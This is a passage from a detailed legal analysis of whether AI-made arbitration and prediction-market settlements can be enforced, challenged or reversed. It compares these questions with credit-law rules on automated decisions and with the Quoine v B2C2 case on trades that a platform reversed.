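
The law professor Imre Szalai makes the best argument on the other side. As Evans reports it, the merchants who campaigned for the Act wanted quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, and Congress let the parties design their own. The Supreme Court has often described arbitration as a matter of contract. If two companies prefer a program that costs little and decides in an hour, the Act's policy is to hold them to their choice. Section 5 also supports Szalai, because it requires courts to follow the parties' agreed method of naming an arbitrator.

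Evans replies that if parties cannot add grounds for vacatur by contract, as *Hall Street* held, they cannot change what counts as an arbitrator either. People may agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, and the agreement may bind them, but the result is not an award. The comparison is imperfect, because *Hall Street* limited what parties can require a court to do, whereas choosing a decider mostly affects the parties themselves and affects the court only when one of them asks for confirmation.

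Consent is also much more meaningful when two construction companies negotiate a clause about AI than when a trader clicks through a platform's terms. Evans would not count standard-form clauses as consent even if Congress legalised AI awards.

David Horton, another law professor, agrees with Evans that the Act covers only decisions by a person, but he concludes that each state may therefore decide whether to enforce AI awards. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes Amy Schmitz, an arbitration scholar at Ohio State University, who also considers enforcement questionable when no human signs off on the award.

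The winner of an ordinary arbitration needs a court because the loser still has the money, whereas a prediction market pays its winners without one. Whether the market's decision is an arbitration award matters when a losing trader sues and the platform argues that the decision was final. If it were an award, the trader would have three months to challenge it, and only on the four grounds in Section 10. If Evans is right that it is not an award, the trader can bring an ordinary contract claim, and the platform must rely on the finality clause in its own terms.

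### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US provider of arbitration, keeps a human as the decider, which avoids the question of whether courts would enforce an award made by an AI. Its AI Arbitrator, launched in November 2025, handles construction disputes between two parties who both opt in, submit only documents and call no witnesses. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards. According to *AI in ADR* (Puri, 2026), the system does not consult the internet while it works.

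According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties first file their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and each party can correct the summary of its own case. The AI then produces a timeline and a list of the main issues, which a human arbitrator reviews and edits. Next, it analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback. Finally, it drafts an award that the arbitrator revises, signs and issues.

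To decide whether AI has assisted an arbitrator or replaced them, Evans asks whether the arbitrator has the time, expertise and evidence to judge the AI's work, feels free to reject it and takes personal responsibility for the award. If the human only checks for obvious errors, the AI is the real arbitrator. Evans considers the AAA's system lawful, which is probably right given its design. But the parties never see the AI's analyses or draft, so a losing party who suspected that the arbitrator had simply signed the draft could not compare it with the award.

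The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI Arbitrator had produced no award as of March 2026, and the AAA does not seem to have announced one since. The AI Arbitrator's page now reports "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35%, without giving the number of cases. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the AAA projected at launch that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a larger cut of 40–50%. The AAA expected to extend the system to other disputes later in 2026 (*AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*, 2026), but the page still describes only construction cases.

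### LaPaglia v. Valve

The first US challenge to an arbitration award over the use of AI did not settle whether courts will enforce such awards. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, brought an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, claiming that its conduct had raised prices. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim with those of 22 other customers over ten days and rejected them all in January 2025.

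*Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (LaPaglia, 2025) alleged that the arbitrator, Saydah, exceeded his powers by outsourcing his decision to AI. Saydah had told the parties that he used ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club, and that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galapagos. He issued a 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the last brief, in a case with a transcript of about 2,000 pages. The award included claims that nobody had put in evidence, such as that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with horror elements.

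The evidence that AI wrote the award was thin. LaPaglia's side asked ChatGPT about a passage, and it answered that the awkward phrasing suggested AI, but chatbots are unreliable at identifying who wrote a text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces Valve's reply, which pointed out that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration for filing citations that AI had made up. The uncited facts are better evidence, but a careless human could also have added them.

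In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction on December 9, 2025, without reaching the question. The Arbitration Act does not itself give federal courts power to hear a petition to vacate an arbitration award. The petition must raise some other question of federal law, or the parties must come from different states and have more than $75,000 at stake. LaPaglia's award was for zero dollars, and he had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June.

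Under the same rule, most traders would have to go to state court. Risch and Gliksman had $2,816 at stake between them in the Khamenei market, too little for either to challenge an award individually in federal court.

### An annulled award in Quebec

On April 22, 2026, the Quebec Superior Court went further in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, annulling the award and telling the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. A care provider and its association had claimed about C$1.2 million from a Quebec health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the claimants had missed a 90-day deadline. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that every legal source cited in the award did not exist, including three court decisions and an article attributed to a real professor.

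The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, later told a trade journal that he had reached the decision himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. The court concluded from the award itself that he had delegated part of his decision, and it did not need an expert to prove the use of AI. It would not annul every award with a false citation, but the invented sources in this one were the only legal support for the reasoning.

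If Jeanniot's account is accurate, the AI did not choose the winner, and the new arbitrator may well reach the same result. The court annulled the award because the parties were entitled to reasons from the person they had chosen. It rejected the other argument for annulment, that the deadline was unlawful, because in Quebec, as in the United States, an error of law is not a ground for annulment.

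A US court might have confirmed the same award. Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to vacate an award, because courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. A losing party would have to show that the arbitrator had let the AI decide. Simson (2026) asks in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone could tell without a blatant sign such as invented cases. As models make fewer such errors, delegation will become harder to detect, even if arbitrators delegate more.

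### California's ban on delegating

California has passed a law that bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The law, Senate Bill 574, adds a section on arbitrators to the state's Code of Civil Procedure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the final text. An arbitrator who relies on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. The bill sets no special start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

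Earlier drafts were stricter. The version Puri discussed in April also directed arbitrators to avoid giving AI any task that could influence a decision, and Puri concluded that it would make the AAA's system virtually unusable in California. The AAA opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). The final text drops the sentence about AI tasks and another that made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award.

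The AI Arbitrator's legal position in California remains uncertain. A system that analyses the issues and drafts the award arguably performs part of the decision-making, even if a human can change every word. The AAA can answer that a judge who edits a law clerk's draft has not delegated the decision. The new section sets no penalty for breaking it. A losing party would presumably argue that an arbitrator who did so had exceeded their powers, which is a ground for vacatur under California law too.

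Federal law could limit the ban, because the Supreme Court has struck down state rules that interfere with the basic features of arbitration. Horton expects a categorical ban on AI to face this objection, unless the Court decides that the Federal Arbitration Act itself requires a human arbitrator.

The new section may also not cover AI judges in markets. It regulates what an arbitrator may delegate to a machine, and a venue like Delphi has no arbitrator. A platform that uses no human can therefore argue that the law does not apply to it, even though a human arbitrator who relies heavily on AI may break that law.

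### Awards that cross borders

A winner who wants to collect in another country usually relies on the New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 countries have joined. Courts in those countries must enforce foreign awards with few exceptions, and, as under the federal Act, a wrong answer is not one of them. They may refuse if the arbitration agreement was invalid, if a party had no proper chance to present its case, or if the award decided matters outside the agreement. They may also refuse if the tribunal or its procedure departed from what the parties had agreed, or if the award is not yet binding or a court in the country where it was made has set it aside. They may refuse, too, if their own law does not allow arbitration of the subject or if enforcement would violate public policy.

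The ground about the tribunal and its procedure is the most likely obstacle to an AI award, because parties who agreed on a human arbitrator did not get one. The Quebec court relied on a similar provision. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* adds that most courts require either a substantial defect or proof that the defect affected the award. Parties who knowingly chose an AI could not easily make this objection, so a court that disliked the result would have to rely on public policy or hold that there was no award at all.

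Portugal and the Netherlands require arbitrators to be human, and France does so for domestic arbitration. England allows a challenge for serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, so Mayer Brown expects a challenge over invented citations to fail if the outcome would have been the same without them. English law, unlike US federal law, also lets a party appeal on a point of law, though parties to international contracts usually exclude that right.

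The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system instead of the award. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they help courts research facts and law and apply the law to a case, or if they are used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution. According to the Act's preamble, this covers dispute resolution whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. Once the high-risk rules apply, these systems will need record-keeping, transparency and effective human oversight. The preamble adds that AI may support a judge's decision but should not replace it.

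It is unclear whether arbitration law covers an AI judge on a prediction market. A platform could argue that a model reporting a football score is carrying out a contract, and that nobody has a dispute yet. That argument weakens once a trader objects and a model rules on the objection.

### Which safeguards does an AI judge have?

Courts let arbitrators' mistakes stand and protect arbitrators from lawsuits because the parties have some control over the procedure and the procedure makes mistakes less likely. The table compares an ordinary arbitration with an AI judge on a venue like Delphi.

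| Safeguard | Human arbitrator | AI judge in a market |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The parties choose the arbitrator or the way of appointing one | Traders can read the model's name and the prompt before they buy |
| Independence | The arbitrator must disclose ties to the parties | The model holds no shares, but the creator who runs it does |
| Hearing | Each side can present evidence and answer the other's | None before payment |
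| Reasons | Usual in commercial cases, though US law does not require them | The model can give them, and a stored run shows what it read |
| Review | A court can vacate the award for fraud, bias or misconduct | Unclear if the answer is not an award |
| Personal responsibility | A named person signs the award and may lose future work | Nobody signs as the decider |

An AI judge compares well with a human arbitrator on consent and reasons. Delphi's traders know more about their judge before they buy than most parties know about how their arbitrator thinks, and the AI's deliberation can be rerun to check it, unlike a human's.

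The lack of a hearing is the most serious weakness. In the Norvia market, a hearing would have let Ana point out that no plane had flown to Lima, and a competent model would probably have corrected itself. Any Yes holder could have supplied the article about Glen Powell that Kota's search missed. An AI could read the traders' submissions in minutes, but dishonest traders could submit false evidence, so the other side would need time to answer it.

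An AI arbitrator's independence depends on who controls the model. A court could vacate an award for evident partiality if the arbitrator held shares in one outcome. A Delphi creator holds such a position, so the model's neutrality does not protect traders.

A platform or creator that asked a court for an arbitrator's immunity would have a weak case. Under *Butz*, the protection depends on a procedure like a court's, and under *Arenson* it requires a dispute that the parties have submitted for a judicial decision. A market that pays on a model's first answer has neither. Its operator is closer to the auditors in *Arenson*, who valued shares and could be sued for carelessness.

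## Who answers for a wrong algorithmic credit decision?

A borrower also gets no hearing when a program refuses a loan, but US and EU law specify which company must explain the refusal, who must correct false data and what they owe if they fail. The American company Fair Isaac sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958, and Congress began regulating the data behind such decisions in 1970. Legislators and courts have therefore had far longer to decide who is responsible for automated mistakes in lending than in prediction markets.

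### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars US lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or age. In 1976, Congress also required lenders to explain, in an adverse action notice, why they turned down an application, closed an account, worsened its terms or declined to raise a credit limit.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*), a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send its decision. A refusal must state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

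The official commentary to the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if they seem odd. If the age of an applicant's car lowered the score, the notice must list it. If a program passes an application and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's review. But the lender need not explain how a factor lowered the score, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

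### Three notices for one applicant

Omar, a hypothetical applicant, wants a $10,000 car loan. The lender's program awards points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 195. Omar gets 135. The lender can choose the reasons for its notice by comparing his points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, a method the commentary accepts.

| Factor | Omar | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
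|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Share of card limits in use | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| Income compared with the loan | 55 | 50 | None |
| Total | 135 | 200 | 65 |

Omar lost the most points for late payments, so the notice has to mention them. He has never paid late, but a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records and sells them to lenders, has put another man's car loan in his file. A clean record earns 70 points, which would bring Omar's total to 200 and get him the loan.

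| What the notice gives as the reason | Does it satisfy Regulation B? | What Omar can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| He did not reach a qualifying score | No | Nothing |
| His income is too low for the loan | No, because it is false | Waste months trying to earn more |
| He paid a car loan late in the past year | Yes | Check his file and find that the loan is not his |

Lenders can easily send the income notice because the CFPB publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and an employee may tick whichever is closest. A 2023 CFPB circular, reprinted in the Federal Register (2024), warned lenders that this breaks the law. It gave the example of an algorithm that rejects someone because of their profession, where a notice citing insufficient projected income would probably not comply. The car-loan notice is more detailed than the rule requires. The stock phrase "delinquent past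 or present credit obligations with others" would probably be enough, and would still lead Omar to check his credit file.

### When a vendor's model decides

Many lenders buy their scores or models from other companies. Regulation B puts the duty to give reasons on the creditor and makes no exception for a bought model. The CFPB concluded in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. Federal Financial Analytics (2022), a consultancy, read this as making lenders responsible for models that are not their own. It warned that some lenders might even have trouble with the automated systems of the government-backed mortgage companies, whose workings they cannot always see.

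Omar's lender can read the reasons off a table of points, but a complex model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways no table captures. Lenders then often run a second program to estimate which inputs mattered most. In the circular, the CFPB also pointed out that these estimates only approximate the model and that the lender must be able to check their accuracy. An AI judge poses much the same problem, because the explanation a language model writes may not describe how it reached its answer.

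Under Regulation B, when an application reaches several lenders through a third party, that party may send the notice for them. A lender is not liable for the third party's mistake if the lender supplied the right information on time and had reasonable procedures. This exception covers mistakes in handling the notice, so it would not excuse a lender whose model supplied false reasons.

A vendor may also be liable, because the regulation defines a creditor as anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms. That could cover a vendor that effectively approves loans, though selling a score may not be enough. An applicant can sue the lender for actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, whether or not the lender can recover the money from the vendor under their contract.

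### The right to dispute wrong data

A correct notice shows Omar where the problem is, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives him a way to fix it. A lender that refuses credit because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that a notice is also due when the lender relied on certain information from other outside sources. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The lender must still give the reasons that Regulation B requires, because the factors behind a bureau's score may differ from the lender's own reasons.

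Once Omar disputes the car loan, the bureau has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if he sends more information in that time. Within five business days it must pass the dispute to the company that reported the loan, which must also investigate. The bureau must then correct or delete anything that is wrong or cannot be verified, and send Omar the result within another five business days. He can ask it to notify lenders that received the report in the past six months.

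The law does not require the car lender to reconsider. Omar has to apply again, perhaps at a higher interest rate or after someone else has bought the car.

An error does not automatically entitle Omar to compensation. A credit bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, but it can meet that standard and still make mistakes. If the bureau was careless, Omar can recover his actual losses. If it broke the law wilfully, a court can award between $100 and $1,000 without proof of loss, plus punitive damages.

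The Supreme Court narrowed these claims in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit bureau TransUnion had compared customers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly flagged the 8,185 members of the class action. The Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses claim damages over the false alerts. It held that the errors in the others' files had not yet harmed them.

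### How often do disputes correct errors?

The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, published a study of credit report errors in early 2013. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three national bureaus. At least one mistake that could matter to their score was found by 262 people, and the bureaus changed the reports of 206 of them (about 79%) after disputes. Scores changed for 13% of the whole group, and about 5% moved into a better risk class, which would probably have earned them a cheaper car loan.

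These figures probably make the system look better than it is, since most people have no researcher to help them. Some of the changed entries may have been accurate, because a bureau must delete what it cannot verify. In 2015 the agency followed up with 121 participants whose disputes were unresolved. Of these, 37 now accepted that their reports were right, and 84 still believed at least one disputed item was wrong.

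Results were worse for complaints to the CFPB, which reported in January 2022 that Equifax, Experian and TransUnion had provided relief in under 2% of the complaints it examined from 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The companies had stopped giving full answers to complaints they suspected came from outsiders such as credit repair firms, which may explain much of the fall. Both studies measure changes to the data, but no comparable study seems to have counted how many refused applicants later got the loan, or how often a specific reason in a notice led someone to find an error.

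Borrowers can't always see the mistakes that harm them. In 2022 a coding error led Equifax to send lenders wrong scores for about three weeks. By the company's count, the scores of fewer than 300,000 people shifted by 25 points or more. The credit reports were unaffected, so anyone who checked their file would have found nothing to dispute. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over the wrong scores and its poor handling of disputes. Individual disputes work best on errors in individual records, so someone other than the consumer has to look for faults in the program.

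### US federal law in late 2026

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars on reasons for refusal, along with another on how companies should investigate credit report disputes. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency explained that it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it planned to limit its own enforcement to what statutes require. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

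The circulars were never binding, so lenders' legal duties did not change. The statute still requires specific reasons, Regulation B still bars lenders from citing only a low score, and the commentary still requires them to disclose the factors they actually used. But lenders no longer have the agency's explicit statement that an opaque model is no excuse, and they have less reason to fear that the agency will take action against them. Applicants can still sue, but those who receive a plausible false reason will seldom know that it is false.

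A change to Regulation B has had more legal effect. For decades, the regulation recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if its practice put a protected group at a disadvantage and it could not justify the practice. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the test, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination. The proposal drew about 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The rule took effect on July 21. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, says the rule practically ended special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups at for-profit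 lenders. The rule left the notice requirements unchanged.

The effects test mattered for algorithms because a program has no intentions but can still produce unequal results. Individual notices cannot reveal this inequality because each applicant sees only the reasons for their own decision. The Fair Housing Act separately covers home loans, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted claims of unintended discrimination under it.

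Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. Fair-housing groups and two firms that test lending models for bias sued in Washington in May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments will run until January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court and says the majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

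### What Massachusetts and Colorado do instead

In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI models to approve and price loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes how false reasons allegedly got into the company's denial notices. Employees who declined an application chose the reason from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked factors that the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school, so employees chose something else. Earnest later used a program to generate the reasons. When the program failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the application without being able to see how the model worked. Earnest denies the allegations.

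The state also objected that, until September 2017, Earnest scored refinancing applicants partly on the average default rate at their college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The claim relied on Massachusetts consumer law as well as the federal Act. A similar case today would have to rely more on state law, at least while the new Regulation B stands.

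Earnest agreed to use models that people can interpret, to be able to check every reason on every notice, and to test its models each year for unfair effects on protected groups. It must keep a record of each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used that prediction. It must also appoint someone to chair an internal oversight team and report to the state each year. Regulation B requires less of other lenders. The $2.5 million went to the state, and the attorney general may decide whether any of it reaches applicants.

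Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, that drops this duty (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)). The new law applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision about a consumer. *Colorado Enacts Replacement for Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026), from RMAI, a trade association for debt buyers, confirms that this includes decisions on lending and other financial services. Companies must tell consumers that they use such a system. They must also explain an unfavourable decision in plain language within 30 days, including the technology's part in it, according to *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026), an article by the security firm Bright Defense.

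The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Like the federal credit rules, it emphasizes explanation, but it also covers many other decisions.

### When the score is the decision in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from making decisions about people solely by automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Exceptions apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law allows it or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement, express their view and contest the decision.

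In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held on December 7, 2023, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

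The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, the woman could ask the bank for an explanation it did not have, while SCHUFA, which had it, would owe her nothing under Article 22. US law avoids the gap by making the lender obtain reasons it can give. The Court instead moved responsibility to the company that knows how the score works. A credit bureau can still fall outside Article 22 where lenders treat the score as one factor among several and actually weigh the others.

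In C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025, the Court considered what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the assessment used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. Under that approach, Omar would learn that he would have got the loan without the late payments, which US law does not require anyone to tell him. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

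Unlike the EU's new product liability rules, the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial losses caused by a breach. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, gives consumers the right to have the lender's staff explain and review a credit assessment that used automated processing. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of the GDPR's Article 22 but kept the right to contest significant automated decisions and obtain human review.

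The AI Act will add duties for companies that build and use credit models, starting on December 2, 2027 (AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, from the European leasing trade body Leaseurope, explains that the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them in late July. The Act's rules on AI in courts and arbitration also start on December 2, 2027.

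### What carries over to settlement

Credit law lets an injured person start with one company. Omar can demand reasons from the lender without first working out whether the fault lay with the model, its developer or the credit bureau. Ana, in the Norvia market, had to choose among five possible defendants, most of whom could plausibly blame another. A rule making the platform responsible for its AI judge, whoever built it, would spare her that choice, and some proposals for governing AI judges would impose such duties.

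The reasoning in SCHUFA also fits a platform that presents UMA's voters or an outside model as the decider. If the platform always pays according to their answer, that answer is in practice the decision, and the platform cannot claim to have exercised its own judgement. But the GDPR would rarely help a trader directly, because Article 22 covers decisions about a person based on personal data, and a model that checks whether an airline flew to Lima is not assessing Ana.

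Specific reasons would take less work to provide in a market than in lending, because a lender owes each refused applicant a separate explanation, whereas one statement can serve everyone who held shares in the same contract. Telling a trader only that "the model found that the event had occurred" is no more useful than telling Omar that his score was low. If Ana were told that the model had treated the start of ticket sales as the launch, she could respond at once. A counterfactual of the kind the Court of Justice suggested would help her even more, by showing that the outcome depended on the meaning of "launch".

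A credit bureau must remove a disputed entry that nobody can confirm, while an optimistic oracle accepts an answer that nobody has challenged. The bureau's rule suits a dispute with one injured person, because deleting a doubtful debt harms Omar's lender only slightly. In a market, rejecting an unproven Yes helps the No holders as much as it hurts the Yes holders, so neither side has an obvious claim to the benefit of the doubt.

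Timing is also harder to copy. Omar's 30-day investigation delays only him, but a 30-day investigation of a market would delay payment to the winners, including the many winners of markets where someone objected only to stall. Platforms would need a much shorter deadline, which is more realistic for checking one public fact than for a bureau tracing somebody's old loan.

The biggest difference is that a lender chooses whether to make a contract, while a judge decides what the parties to an existing contract owe each other. Nobody has a general right to a loan. A lender may refuse Omar for a poor reason as long as the reason is lawful and the notice states it truthfully. Credit law mainly protects his chance to be considered on accurate data. Ana had already paid $8,000 for a promise of $20,000 if Norvia did not launch in time, so a truthful explanation of the model's error would still leave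 her without the money she was owed.

Lenders also have a financial reason to be accurate, which platforms lack. A lender that approves someone who cannot repay loses its own money, and one that refuses a good customer loses the interest. A prediction market collects its fees whichever side it pays.

The closest parallel in credit is a decision about an existing account. If a bank wrongly cuts a customer's credit limit or closes the account, it must send a notice within 30 days, and the customer can ask for the decision to be reversed. The bank can restore the limit without taking anything from another customer. Once a market has paid the Yes holders, Ana's loss is harder to reverse because her $20,000 is in their wallets.

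## Can a wrong settlement be undone, and who pays?

If the platform had held the pot until someone caught the error, it could have paid Ana her $20,000 from it. If it has already paid out the pot, it could take the money back from the Yes holders. Failing that, someone could pay her from their own funds, or an insurer or a reserve could cover the loss.

| Remedy | What it needs | Who bears the cost |
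|---|---|---|
| Delay before finality | Someone who notices the error in time, and someone with the power to change the answer | Winners, who wait for their money |
| Reversal | Control over the money and a legal right to take it back | Recipients, including those who have spent it |
| Compensation | A party with enough money and a duty or motive to pay | That party |
| Insurance or a reserve | Money set aside beforehand and a rule on who may claim | All traders, through fees |

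Delaying the payout is usually the cheapest option, because none of the money has left the pot. At 5% interest, holding $100,000 for two more days costs the winners about $27. In the Norvia market, two days would have given Ana time to object. But a delay doesn't help with errors that nobody spots, and traders who want to bet again immediately may mind the wait far more than the lost interest.

### Why it is hard to take money back

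A bank can often correct a mistaken transfer because it controls the receiving account. On a blockchain, normally only the holder of a wallet's key can send money out of it. A platform's programmers can give an administrator the power to change a payout, but that power covers only the money still in the smart contract. Half of Polymarket's markets have their first withdrawal within about three minutes of the payout, by Nechepurenko's count. The administrator could also use this power to reverse correct settlements, so traders have to trust whoever holds it.

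There are two ways around this, both drastic. Companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can often freeze them in a particular wallet, though they mostly do so for courts and police. The users of a blockchain can also agree to change the ledger, as Ethereum's users did in 2016 to undo the theft of more than $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Those who objected kept the old ledger running as a separate currency.

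Even when a platform can reverse a settlement, doing so may hurt people who relied on it. Suppose an early Yes holder sells 10,000 shares to Cara for 99 cents each after a market has resolved to Yes. If the platform then changes the result to No, Cara loses $9,900 and the early holder keeps the profit. Reliance also matters in the law on mistaken payments. In England and the United States, a person who received money by mistake must usually return it, but may have a defence if they spent it in good faith before learning of the mistake.

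### B2C2 v. Quoine

The leading decision on a platform that reversed automated trades is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker, meaning it kept offers to buy and sell open so that others could trade at any time. A program set these offers using prices from other exchanges.

On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made offers to trade ether for bitcoin. The program could no longer fetch prices, so it stopped making offers. The alert for such failures was switched off, and nobody noticed. Over the next six days, other customers used up the remaining offers.

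By the night of April 19, there were so few offers left that the platform wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which came from a trading firm called B2C2. The firm's program normally set its prices by the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders to go by. That was about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin.

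In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. One of the two buyers had only some 13.5 bitcoin, but the platform, Quoine, did not check whether customers could cover such purchases and spent about 3,000 bitcoin on that buyer's behalf. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back.

Under Quoine's own terms, a filled order was "irreversible". B2C2 sued and won at trial in 2019, and in February 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of breach of contract by four judges to one. Quoine relied on a notice it had put on its website a month before the trades, which allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the notice was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not told its users that it was changing the terms. It also refused to read an unwritten power to reverse trades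 into the contract, because the written terms excluded one.

B2C2 did not get the bitcoin back, however. In a follow-up ruling, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge limited B2C2 to financial compensation because he thought the price had risen so much that returning the bitcoin would cause Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount for later. Quoine had deducted about 3,085 bitcoin, worth roughly $3.8 million at the time and $12 million at the date of the trial judgment, so the date a court chooses for valuing such a loss can greatly change the compensation.

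### When both traders are programs

Quoine's main defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. These tests are hard to apply here because two programs made the trades at midnight, and neither side's staff knew about them until the morning.

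The majority noted that both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. It therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the writing of the program until the trade. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and had thought a trade at that price unlikely. It added that the two customers had been mistaken about whether the platform would work properly, not about the price, which their orders left open.

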